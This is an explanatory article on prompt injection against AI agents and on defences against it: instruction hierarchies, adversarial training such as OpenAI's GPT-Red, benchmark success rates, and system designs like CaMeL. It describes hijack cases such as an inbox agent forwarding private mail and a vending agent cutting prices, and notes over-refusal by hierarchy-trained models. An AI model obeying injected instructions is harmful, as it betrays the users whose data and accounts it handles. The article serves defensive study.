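# Prompt injection and instruction-hierarchy defences in deployed language models

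## What prompt injection is and how its success is measured

Prompt injection is an attack in which text supplied to a language model makes it follow instructions that override those of its developer or user. It does the most damage when the model is an agent, meaning that it can take actions through tools such as email, a browser or a command line. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise an inbox, and one of the emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the last month of private messages to an outside address. The agent has to read that email to summarise it, and if the attack works, it forwards the messages as though the user had asked it to. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two of its Claude models gives this example and notes that such an attack is serious when the agent can both read private data and act on the user's behalf.

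The attacker only had to send an email, without stealing a password or breaking into a server. Security researchers and AI companies disagree about how far better models or surrounding software can fix this vulnerability, and developers who build on commercial models need to know who is right.

The attack is possible because software combines an agent's instructions and the content it reads into a single input. The developer of the email agent writes a system prompt, the standing instructions that come before any conversation, and the user types a request. When the agent opens the inbox, the software appends the emails as a tool result, the term for any content that a tool returns to the model. The software then turns all of this into one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words), and the model produces its next action from the whole sequence.

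In the message format that OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out, the application assigns every message a role (system, developer, user, assistant or tool), so the model cannot choose it. *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026) is therefore a little too strong in claiming that nothing inside the sequence marks one span as the developer's orders and another as mere material. But nothing enforces these labels. An operating system can block a program from a protected file whatever the program contains, whereas a language model has only a learned tendency to read text labelled as a tool result without obeying it, and an attacker writes text that works against that tendency.

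### Where the term comes from

Simon Willison, a software developer, named the attack "prompt injection" on 12 September 2022. The day before, Riley Goodside had posted examples in which GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, was instructed to translate a passage but followed a competing instruction inside the passage instead. It did so even after Goodside added a warning to the original instruction that the passage might contain tricks. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) argued that this was a security flaw because companies were already building products by joining a customer's text to a prompt written in advance. Within days, Twitter users had used the attack to take over a recruitment start-up's bot that replied automatically to posts about remote work. According to Rijo, a company called Preamble had already reported the flaw privately to OpenAI in May 2022 under the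 name "command injection".

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an attack on databases. If a program builds a database query by joining its own text to whatever a visitor types, the visitor can change what the query does by typing a fragment of query language. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's data to the database separately. Willison wanted language models to take instructions and data separately too. An OpenAI model of the time already did this, but attacks placed in the data input still worked. By April 2023 Willison had concluded that the fix was extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, on the architecture of the day. Whether that makes the flaw permanent is still disputed.

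### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

Goodside's examples were direct prompt injection, in which the user types an attack meant to override the developer's rules. The developer is usually the victim. Willison showed, for instance, that a user could get a translation service to print its confidential prompt.

The inbox case is indirect prompt injection, in which a third party places the instruction in content that the model reads while working for someone else. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues introduced the concept in *Not what you've signed up for* (February 2023), pointing out that everyone had until then assumed the attacker was the user. They showed that attackers could plant text in web pages, emails or code repositories and wait for an application to retrieve it, and they demonstrated this on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and their own test applications.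 The possible harms they list include data theft, fraud, slanted summaries, denial of service and self-spreading attacks. For example, an email assistant that can both read and send mail could pass an injected instruction on to the next inbox. They compared processing retrieved text to running arbitrary code, which security engineers take seriously because they have learned over decades never to run code from strangers.

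Prompt injection differs from a jailbreak, which is an attempt to make a model give help that its safety rules forbid, such as instructions for building a weapon. The two can overlap, because a user may override a developer's rules to get forbidden help, and Greshake and colleagues count attacks that get round content restrictions as prompt injection. The difference still matters for defence. People have good reasons to ask their assistants to forward a month of email, so a model that has learned to refuse harmful requests may not refuse when the same request comes from an attacker.

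### The instruction hierarchy

An instruction hierarchy is a ranking of instruction sources that determines which instruction a model should follow when two conflict. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), OpenAI researchers wrote that one of the main weaknesses behind these attacks was that models often gave a developer's system prompt the same priority as text from untrusted users and third parties. They proposed an explicit ranking and trained a model to follow it.

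OpenAI has since published a detailed ranking, which it calls the chain of command, in its Model Spec, the public document on how it wants its models to behave. On 29 October 2026 the company reorganised the document around five values, and the ranking now sits under the first, "be faithful to human intent". The document assigns each principle to one of five levels, which 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report on the revision, describes as follows. No instruction in a conversation can override a Root principle. OpenAI sets System principles according to the product and the user's age, and neither developers nor users can change them. Developers can change Developer principles. Users can switch off User principles by saying so explicitly, while context alone can override a Guideline if it makes clear that the Guideline does not fit. According to Newsroom America's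 *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

Emails and web pages rank at the bottom of the hierarchy. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec lists tool messages under the heading "No Authority", along with the model's own earlier messages and any quoted or untrusted text inside other messages. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found the hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged". One change concerns prompt injection. The 2025 version treated a malicious instruction on a website as one way a model could end up with the wrong goal, whereas the new version lists manipulation by third parties as a separate risk category.

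To apply the ranking under the 2025 text, a model should first collect every candidate instruction from the Model Spec itself and from the plain text of system, developer and user messages. Each has the authority of its source. The model should then discard any instruction that conflicts with the wording or evident intent of a higher-ranking one, that a later message at the same level has replaced, or that looks like a mistake, and follow the rest. Text in a tool result is a candidate only if someone with authority has delegated authority to it.

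The email agent's developer might instruct it never to send mail outside the company without asking the user first.

- The user asks for the summary as five bullet points. This instruction ranks below the developer's but does not conflict with it, so the agent should follow it.
- The user asks the agent to send the summary straight to a friend at another firm, without stopping to check. This conflicts with the developer's rule. The rule wins, and the agent should ask before it sends anything.
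- An email asks the agent to forward private messages to an outside address. The agent should not weigh this against the developer's rule in the first place, because an email has no authority to give instructions.

Delegation complicates the last of these. If a user tells the agent to work through a checklist in a colleague's email, the agent should follow the checklist but refuse any item the user would never have endorsed. OpenAI has made this kind of judgement more important. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the October revision, the company wrote that models need to go beyond interpreting specific instructions and understand people's intentions. The revision accordingly has a new section on context, which covers memories, files and the output of tools. So an email may properly change what the agent believes the user wants, but the agent should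 not treat it as a command. This rule is easy to state but harder to apply, because the model has to make the distinction for every email, and some senders deliberately try to obscure it.

The ranking also describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. OpenAI wrote in 2025, and repeats in the new version, that its deployed models do not yet fully reflect the document. Only testing can show how often a model departs from the ranking under attack.

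### Counting successful attacks

The usual measure of prompt injection's success is the attack success rate, a term that covers several quantities. Success per attempt is the share of all attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. Success within *k* attempts is the probability that an attacker succeeds at least once in *k* tries. The share of scenarios broken is the proportion of test situations, each with its own task and tools, in which at least one attempt succeeded.

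The share of attempts that succeed and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds can differ widely for the same model, and the second means little without the number of attempts per scenario. Anthropic ran two tests of Claude Opus 5 without extra safeguards. In the first, the model acted as a browser agent in 110 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. The attacks succeeded in 2.09% of attempts and in 7 scenarios, or 6%. In the second, a coding test, an attacking program that had trained on the test scenarios made 200 attempts at each of 40. It succeeded in 2.68% of attempts, but in 27 scenarios, or 68%.

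Simple arithmetic links the measures if every attempt is independent of the others and equally likely to succeed. Call the chance of success on one attempt *p*. An attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

When *p* is very small, this is roughly *k* times *p*, so fifteen attempts give the attacker nearly fifteen times the chance of success that one attempt gives.

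In September 2026 Anthropic published results for Opus 5 on a benchmark of stored attacks run by the security firm Gray Swan. The measured success rate was 0.4% for one attempt and 4.8% for fifteen. The formula gives 1 − 0.996^15, or about 5.8%, for fifteen attempts. Rounding does not explain the gap, because a rate reported as 0.4% could be as low as 0.35%, which still implies 5.1%.

The better explanation is that successes cluster in some scenarios, while others hold however often the attacker tries. A second success in the same scenario adds nothing to the count of attackers who got through. Suppose, for illustration, that one scenario in eight gives way on 3.2% of attempts and the other seven never do. The average is still 0.4% per attempt, but the chance of a success within fifteen attempts drops to 4.8%, the measured value. The clustering is stronger in the browser test, where Opus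 5 failed on 23 of 1,100 attempts. If those failures had been independent, they would have broken about 21 scenarios, but they broke 7.

Results for older Claude models show that the gap widens as the number of attempts increases. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's figures for Opus 4.5 at one, ten and a hundred attempts. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's February 2026 results for Opus 4.6 working through a graphical interface, where the model looks at a screen and clicks. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), a post on Bruce Schneier's security blog, also gives a July result for Opus 5 on an earlier, smaller version of the Gray Swan benchmark.

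| Model and test | One attempt | Attempts allowed | Formula gives | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78.6% |
| Opus 5, July version | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Opus 5, September version | 0.4% | 10 | 3.9% | 3.6% |
| Opus 5, September version | 0.4% | 15 | 5.8% | 4.8% |

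Because successful attacks cluster, more than a third of the attackers in the Opus 4.5 test would still have failed after a hundred tries, whereas under the formula almost all would have succeeded. But a low average doesn't protect users whose agents work in areas where attacks succeed more often. On the same benchmark, Claude Fable 5.1, the more robust model that Anthropic released in September, had an overall attack success rate of 1.0% within fifteen attempts. The rate was 4.1% for agents that operate a graphical interface, 0.3% for coding agents, and 0.0% for agents that call tools directly.

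Opus 5's fifteen-attempt attack success rate rose from 2.0% in July to 4.8% in September, though nothing in the results suggests that the model got worse. Anthropic's September results included nine new scenarios and 670 new attacks. The company had also begun testing with its blocking classifiers switched on. These classifiers hand certain requests to an older model. An attack success rate depends on the attacks and the test configuration as well as the model, so two rates from different attack sets do not show which of two models is safer.

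### One email and ten thousand inboxes

An attacker can also use email to try once against each of many people, and the extra addresses cost almost nothing. Single attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time with Anthropic's dedicated defences against prompt injection turned off. If an attacker emailed 10,000 inboxes, each with an agent that summarised the message, the expected number of agents that obeyed at that rate would be ten, even though a risk of one in a thousand may sound tolerable to an individual user. If the outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one agent obeyed would be 1 − 0.999^10,000, or about 99.995%.

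The outcomes are not independent, though, and assuming that they are is less accurate here than it was for repeated attempts. The 10,000 agents may be copies of one model, running under one system prompt and reading the same email, so wording that gets past one copy is more likely to get past the others. The runs still differ in the rest of the inbox, how each user phrased the request, and the randomness in how a model generates text. Anthropic describes the extreme case, in which an email sent to a thousand inboxes compromises every agent that summarises it.

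An average success rate of 0.1% can produce very different outcomes. If 10,000 agents fail independently, about ten obey the malicious email in nearly every mailing. If their failures are perfectly correlated, nothing happens in 999 mailings out of 1,000, and in the remaining one all 10,000 agents forward their users' mail. If one malicious email in a hundred works on a tenth of the agents and the rest never work, most mailings fail and the occasional one compromises about a thousand people. The expected number of victims is ten in every case, but a security team would prepare very differently for frequent small incidents than for a rare large one.

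An email that succeeds against one copy of a model will presumably succeed against other copies, since Gray Swan built its benchmark from attacks that had worked across several different models. The 0.1% success rate is a mean over 1,804 stored attacks, most of which fail against Fable 5.1, and an attacker who learns which ones work has no reason to send the others. A company that runs ten thousand copies of one agent therefore needs to know how often the most effective email succeeds, which it cannot work out from the mean.

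## The case that competition and training will fix the models

The companies that sell these models have a commercial reason to make even the most effective malicious email fail. An agent that can only summarise mail is worth much less to a business than one that can also answer it, pay invoices and change records, and a business will hesitate to allow any of that while a stranger's email can take control. An optimistic argument starts from this point:

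1. Customers will not give agents access to money, private data or important systems unless the agents resist injection.
2. Providers want those customers, so they compete on resistance.
3. Training can supply the resistance.
4. Measured failure rates are falling, which suggests that the training works.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic makes the whole argument, but each supplies parts of it. The premise about training comes from OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), which describes a model built to attack other models and predicts a "flywheel for safety" in which each generation helps make the next more robust. Both companies report falling failure rates in the system cards for new models. On competition, Anthropic's September card charts Claude against rival models and describes all Claude models as "substantially more robust than other frontier models". The claim about customers has the least support.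 OpenAI's *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) came near it when it left open whether models could become robust enough "to enable high-stakes agentic applications".

Customers might care about the success rate of injections because it limits how large a loss they can reasonably risk when using an agent. Suppose that each task is worth *b* to the customer, a fraction *a* of tasks meets an injection, an injection succeeds with probability *p*, and a success costs the customer *L*. Using an agent is worthwhile only if *b* is greater than *a* × *p* × *L*, so the largest loss worth risking is *b* / (*a* × *p*). If a task is worth $1 and one task in a thousand meets an injection, that limit is $25,000 at a success rate of 4% and $500,000 at 0.2%. A provider that cuts its failure rate twentyfold can therefore sell agents for work with twenty times as much at stake. The calculation holds *a* constant,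 though, and attackers will presumably send more injections as the potential gain grows.

The argument also assumes that customers know *p*. VentureBeat addressed this gap in an article that compared what the large developers disclose and called for more detailed figures. Its example was a jailbreak test of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 by an outside firm, Promptfoo, in which the success rate rose from 4.3% to 78.5% when the attacker could continue over several turns. OpenAI's system card had no equivalent measurement. OpenAI has since added injection results to its GPT-5.6 card, in the summer, and in September it reported a score on the outside benchmark that Anthropic uses. Competition would explain the change, but so would pressure from researchers or regulators.

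### Learning which instructions to follow

The argument that training will fix the models goes back to *The Instruction Hierarchy*, in which Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained the chat model GPT-3.5 Turbo on examples of ranking instructions by source. A model that ignored every instruction from a lower-ranking source would resist injection perfectly but be useless, because users rank below developers and still expect answers. The researchers therefore needed examples of instructions to follow as well as instructions to ignore.

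For the first kind, they had a language model write requests with several parts, such as "write a twenty-line poem in Spanish", and then split each request into its parts. The request for a poem might go in the system prompt and the request for Spanish in the user's message. They trained the model to give the answer it would have given if the whole request had been in the system prompt.

When instructions conflicted, the researchers trained the model to answer as though it had never seen the lower-ranking one. For example, a system prompt might forbid legal advice, and a user might try to trick the model into giving some. The correct answer followed the rule, and the researchers sometimes found one by sampling answers until a second model confirmed that one complied. If the model had no sensible way to continue, they trained it to refuse.

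In some tasks, the model should not follow any instructions in the text it is given. When a developer asks for a translation, for example, the model should translate everything the user pastes in, including any commands. For these tasks, the researchers warned a model to treat the text as data and discarded the cases in which the injection still succeeded. They then trained the model on the remaining answers with the warning removed, so that it learned to behave as if the warning were there.

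For web pages, the researchers trained an attacker model to plant instructions in search results and rewarded it whenever it confused the target model. They then trained the target to give the answer it would have given without the planted text. They treated every instruction on a web page as illegitimate, a cruder approach than that of the current Model Spec, which allows for delegation.

Wallace and colleagues compared the resulting model with one that had the same general training but none of the hierarchy examples. Resistance improved on every main test, by as much as 63% for attempts to extract the system prompt. It also rose by up to 34% against attacks they had deliberately left out of the training data, including jailbreaks and injections through tools other than the browser. This second result matters more to the optimistic argument, because no provider can train on every future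 attack. Describing the ranking in a system prompt, without any training, worked far less well.

The trained model more often refused harmless questions about its system prompt and harmless requests worded like jailbreaks. The researchers expected more data to solve this, but they thought their models were "likely still vulnerable" to determined attackers and planned to train directly against stronger attacks.

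### Rewarding the right choice

By March 2026 OpenAI was teaching the ranking through reinforcement learning, in which a model becomes more likely to repeat responses that score well. Trainers generate a conversation with two conflicting instructions, let the model respond, and reward it for following the right one. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) explains how this can go wrong. If the instructions are complicated, a model may be penalised for failing to carry them out rather than for following the wrong one. If another language model assigns the scores, it will sometimes misjudge a subtle conflict. A model may also learn to refuse everything because that earns a high reward.

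OpenAI designed a set of training tasks called IH-Challenge to avoid these problems. In each task, a higher-ranking source sets a simple rule, such as to answer only "yes" or "no", and a lower-ranking source then tries to get the model to break it. A short Python script checks whether the model's reply obeys the rule, so no grader has to interpret the reply. The tasks vary enough that no single trick earns a high reward on all of them. For example, a model that refused every request would break the yes-or-no rule.

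OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Mini on these tasks and called it GPT-5 Mini-R. The table shows some of its results, scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better. TensorTrust is an academic test drawn from an online game in which some players write protective system prompts and others try to defeat them.

| Test | GPT-5 Mini | GPT-5 Mini-R |
|---|---|---|
| TensorTrust, user against system prompt | 0.86 | 0.94 |
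| TensorTrust, user against developer | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| OpenAI's test, user against system prompt | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| OpenAI's test, user against developer | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| OpenAI's test, developer against system prompt | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Avoiding needless refusals, IH-Challenge | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Avoiding needless refusals, TensorTrust | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 0.83 | 0.83 |
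| Chat win rate against OpenAI's o1 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

Although the training tasks were simple, the gains carried over to tests that looked quite different, and GPT-5 Mini-R also became better at ignoring malicious instructions in tool results. OpenAI measured this second improvement on CyberSecEval 2, an academic benchmark, and on an internal set that included attacks like one demonstrated on an older version of its Atlas browser. The internal set was static, so the result does not extend to attackers who change their approach when they fail.

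The last two rows weaken the commercial argument. OpenAI lists them under the heading "No capability regressions", yet the trained model won fewer chat comparisons and its preference score fell from 0.46 to 0.40. Customers see the quality of a model's answers every day but may never see an injection, so a provider competing for them has to weigh a visible loss in quality against a security gain that few will notice. GPT-5 Mini-R was an internal model, so OpenAI did not have to make that choice in public.

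### Training against an attacker that learns

In July 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-Red, an attacker that improves as the model does, which IH-Challenge did not include. Companies had relied on red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, but people work slowly and cannot produce enough varied attacks to train a model on. Automated red-teaming uses another model to generate the attacks.

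OpenAI trained GPT-Red through self-play, much as chess programs improve by playing against themselves. Each training scenario specifies what counts as a successful attack and which part of the environment the attacker controls, such as a banner on a web page, the body of an email or part of a local file. GPT-Red writes an injection and revises it based on the target's response. It receives a reward for causing a genuine failure, while the defending models receive one for both resisting the attack and finishing the user's original task, so refusing to work earns them nothing. Both sides train at the same time, so as the defenders improve, old attacks stop working and GPT-Red has to find stronger and more varied ones.

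OpenAI used the defenders in self-play to improve GPT-Red. After training GPT-Red, the company used it to write injections for training GPT-5.6, the model that customers would get. Earlier versions of the attacker had contributed to each production model since GPT-5.3. OpenAI gave GPT-Red as much computing power as some of its largest post-training runs (the stage that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant), and it keeps the attacker in-house so that nobody else can use it.

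OpenAI recreated an earlier public competition in indirect injection to compare GPT-Red with human red-teamers. Both devised attacks on GPT-5.1 in scenarios GPT-Red had not trained on. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the humans. Some of that gap may reflect persistence, since a program can keep trying long after a person gives up. GPT-5.1 also predates the models that trained against GPT-Red's precursors, so this result shows that OpenAI has a strong attacker, but not how well its newer models resist one.

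GPT-Red also succeeded against a real product, an AI agent built by Andon Labs that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red attacked the live agent and got it to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order an item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. OpenAI reported the weaknesses, and new safeguards are being tested. In a separate test of ten data-theft scenarios against OpenAI's Codex coding agent, GPT-Red succeeded in more scenarios than GPT-5.5 did when told to play the attacker.

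The optimistic argument depends on the defenders' improvement. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a class of direct injections that succeeded in more than 95% of attempts against GPT-5.1 but succeed in fewer than 10% against GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in its family. GPT-5.6 Sol also failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, and on OpenAI's hardest direct benchmark it had a sixth as many failures as the company's best model of four months earlier. OpenAI found no loss of general ability and no rise in needless refusals, so the model does not seem to have improved simply by doing less.

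A bigger training run produces a better attacker, and training against a better attacker produces a more robust model. If that continues, resistance to attacks should improve along with capability, which is what OpenAI means by a flywheel. But customers face attackers from outside OpenAI, so the method protects them only if GPT-Red finds the kinds of attack that those outsiders will find. A model's record against GPT-Red is weak evidence that GPT-Red finds them.

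### Results on OpenAI's own test

Early results were worse for indirect injection than for direct injection. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported in August that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when an attack came straight from the user, but failed more often when it came through tools and outside content. Indirect attacks are the ones that matter to someone whose agent reads email.

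A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections on the company's internal test, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The failure rate fell about eighteenfold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. Astra scored 99.99% on direct attacks. OpenAI also retired two older injection tests because recent models passed nearly everything on them.

Astra is OpenAI's top model, but many customers run something smaller. According to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, OpenAI reported 97.13% for GPT-6 Sol on 7 October. That is a failure rate of 2.87%, nearly fourteen times Astra's. If the test did not change, GPT-6 Sol fails only about a quarter less often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. A company that deploys Sol therefore gets much less resistance to injection than Astra's score suggests.

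The internal test also favours Astra, because its attacks come from GPT-Red and OpenAI trained Astra with the same approach. A test with attacks from another source gives a better idea of how far the improvement extends.

### Results on the Gray Swan benchmark

The attacks in Gray Swan's benchmark come from public competitions in which people write indirect injections against leading models. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe one of these competitions in a paper whose authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, and the British and American government institutes that test AI. Gray Swan removes duplicates and replays a stored selection of the remaining attacks against new models, so the benchmark is fixed.

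The version Anthropic used in September has 37 scenarios, in which an agent writes code, calls tools or operates a graphical interface. The attacks are designed to cause irreversible harm, such as stealing or destroying data, compromising a system or moving money. Two days later, OpenAI published results on what appears to be almost the same collection, with 1,810 attacks to Anthropic's 1,804. The table combines the two sets of results.

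| Model | Success within 15 attempts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.2% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | OpenAI |
| Most other rivals | 24% to 53% | Anthropic |

OpenAI's rate fell from 27.0% to 8.5% in one generation, so the improvement extends beyond GPT-Red's attacks. But the drop here is about threefold, compared with eighteenfold on the internal test. The difference in units does not obviously explain the gap. If attempts were independent, the two rates would correspond to about 2.1% and 0.6% per attempt, a fall of three and a half times, though clustering makes that conversion rough. The simplest explanation is that Astra learned most about the kind of attack it trained on. Some of the threefold improvement may not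 come from training, because OpenAI tested Astra with its safeguards switched on.

Claude's results have also improved over time. In an earlier Gray Swan test, attackers given ten attempts broke Opus 4.5 33.6% of the time, and The Decoder reported rates as high as 92% for rivals such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro within the attempts allowed. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had set a record for the lowest rate on a Gray Swan benchmark, and Fable 5.1 has the best result on the current one, at 0.7% within ten attempts. The attacks changed between these tests, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but easier attacks are unlikely to explain all of it. Later in September, Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5 matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test in its system card. But Opus 5.5 also had the lowest refusal rate of the models tested on malicious coding and computer-use requests,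 so progress on injection does not guarantee progress on misuse.

The September figures describe both companies' previous releases. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared on 9 November, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November. Customers should not assume that a newer model scores better.

### How much the benchmark can show

The 1.0% for Fable 5.1 rests on very few events. Anthropic counted five successful attacks in 7,124 runs, or about 193 runs for each of 37 scenarios. If an attack succeeded in one of a scenario's 193 runs, fifteen runs picked at random would include that success about 8% of the time. If five scenarios had one success each, the average across all 37 would be about 1%, the published figure. By chance, the five successes could easily have been two or eight, so the true rate might be nearer 0.4% or 1.7%.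 Even so, Fable 5.1 is clearly ahead of Opus 5, which would have about 28 successes in the same number of runs at its rate of 0.4% per attempt.

Comparisons between companies are less reliable, because their models were tested with different protections. Gray Swan ran the Claude models without their dedicated defences against injection, but with general classifiers that pass some requests to an older model. It tested other companies' models through their public services, which may add their own defences. Qwen 3.8, a Chinese model, was not tested on the graphical-interface scenarios, where Fable 5.1 did worst.

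The classifiers also make Fable 5.1's excellent coding score partly a score for the older Claude Opus 4.8, which handled roughly half of the coding runs. The substitution hardly affected the result. One attack succeeded in the 1,653 runs that Opus 4.8 handled, and four succeeded in the 5,471 that Fable 5.1 handled itself.

A more serious problem is that the attacks were written for other models. Anthropic explains that models targeted in the competitions do worse on the benchmark because people tailored their attacks to those models. To keep the comparison fair, it reports results only for models that were not targets. This is reasonable for ranking models, but the chart doesn't show how well each model resists attacks tailored to it, which attackers will write once it is popular.

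The rise in Opus 5's rate from 2.0% to 4.8% between July and September shows how much the choice of attacks can matter. If the 28 older scenarios still averaged 2.0%, the nine that Anthropic added would have to average about 13.5% to produce the September figure. The real gap is probably smaller, since some of the new attacks may belong to old scenarios. OpenAI's comparison of GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra avoids this problem because it used the same attacks on both models.

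Gray Swan built its benchmark from human-written attacks, but in OpenAI's experiment the program GPT-Red broke far more scenarios than people did. A model could therefore resist nearly everything the human competitors thought of and still fail against a program that searches harder. Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can create "a false sense of security", and in its coding tests an adaptive attacker, one that changes its attacks in response to the defence, broke nearly every scenario.

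## The case for securing the system around the model

A developer can assume that the model will sometimes follow instructions in a malicious email, and limit what happens when it does. Ordinary software enforces these limits regardless of what the model outputs. Security researchers call such a control a system-level defence. For example, an email agent with no tool for sending mail cannot forward anyone's messages, even when an attacker controls every word the model writes.

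Willison has argued for securing the system around the model since 2023. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) wrote that stopping 99% of attacks is a failing grade in security, because attackers will look for the other 1%. He has since accepted that training helps. Willison (2026) described a public challenge in which 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts to get a secret out of an email assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6, and nobody succeeded. He still advised against deploying any system in which an injection could do irreversible damage, since a more sophisticated attacker might get through. Even for attackers of the same skill, 6,000 failures would rule out only success rates above about one in 2,000 with 95% confidence, assuming the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed.

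Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, point out that parameterised queries stopped SQL injection, rather than better recognition of malicious queries. Natural language has no grammar that separates commands from data, so they conclude that the separation has to happen outside the model. They work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on that principle. Researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of California, Berkeley, have built defences of this kind, and Schneier (2025), in *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security*, wrote that DeepMind's version seemed "an important advance".

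Database programmers give up almost nothing by using parameterised queries, because no legitimate visitor needs to rewrite a query. But people want agents to read emails and act on them, so a control that stops emails from causing actions also stops some of the agents' work. Nearly everyone agrees that software can block an action, but they disagree about how much an agent can still do once that software is in place.

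### Removing one ingredient

The simplest defence is to avoid building the most dangerous kind of agent, which has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes how this combination lets an attacker steal data. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft. The way to send data out is the easiest to overlook, because an agent that cannot send email may still leak data through a link it shows the user or an image it loads from an outside server. Users can also combine all three by accident when they connect tools from different suppliers.

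Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea from theft to other kinds of damage. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate with the outside. An agent that needs all three should not act without supervision. Meta applies the rule to an email assistant, which can comply in any of three ways:

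- It reads only mail from trusted senders, so the malicious email never reaches the model.
- It works without private data or sensitive systems, for instance in a test environment, so a hijacked agent has nothing worth stealing.
- It reads everything but sends mail only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft.

Each version gives up something the user wanted. So does Meta's example of a research assistant that browses the web inside a sandbox, an isolated environment without the user's logged-in accounts. An attacker who hijacks the assistant finds little to steal, but the user cannot ask it to check a bank balance. Meta presents the rule as a stopgap until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, so the company has not ruled out the optimistic view.

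Human approval lets an agent keep all three properties but interrupts the user. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) called approval the best defence then available but predicted that it would work badly. He argued that people use an assistant to avoid tedium, and that if it asks about everything they will learn to click "OK" without reading. Meta likewise lists a user who blindly confirms a warning among the ways a compliant design can fail.

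In a passage that Willison quotes, *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents* (2025) sets the stricter condition that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input cannot trigger any consequential action. An agent built this way is less general, and the paper offers developers six patterns for trading generality for security.

### Separating the planner from the reader

In 2023, Willison proposed dividing the assistant between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but never reads untrusted content. A quarantined model reads that content but has no tools. Ordinary software, which Willison called the controller, passes work between them using placeholder names.

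If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the privileged model tells the controller to fetch the email and store it under a name. It then tells the controller to pass the email to the quarantined model to summarise, store the summary under a second name, and display it. The privileged model handles only the two names, so nothing written in the email can reach it.

Willison described this solution as "pretty bad". It is complicated to build and unpleasant to use, and a single mistake that passes raw text to the privileged model removes the protection. It also had a flaw that he learned of only in 2025. If the quarantined model extracts an address from a document, an attacker can plant an instruction that makes it return a different address. The privileged model then carries out the correct plan but sends the user's file to the wrong person.

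In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich found that flaw and designed CaMeL to fix it. CaMeL keeps the two models and tracks where every value came from. The privileged model writes its whole plan as a short program before any untrusted data arrives. A custom interpreter runs the program and attaches tags, called capabilities, that record each value's source and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a security policy.

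Willison gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

1. The privileged model reads the request and writes a program with three steps: fetch the last email, have the quarantined model find Bob's address in it, and send a reminder with a fixed subject and text to that address.
2. The interpreter fetches the email, which the policy always allows, and treats it as a possible source of untrusted text.
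3. The quarantined model returns an address, which has to be in the format of an email address. The interpreter treats this as untrusted too, because it came from the email.
4. The policy allows the agent to send mail only to trusted recipients. If the user's policy already lists the address, the reminder goes out. If it does not, the system can ask the user.

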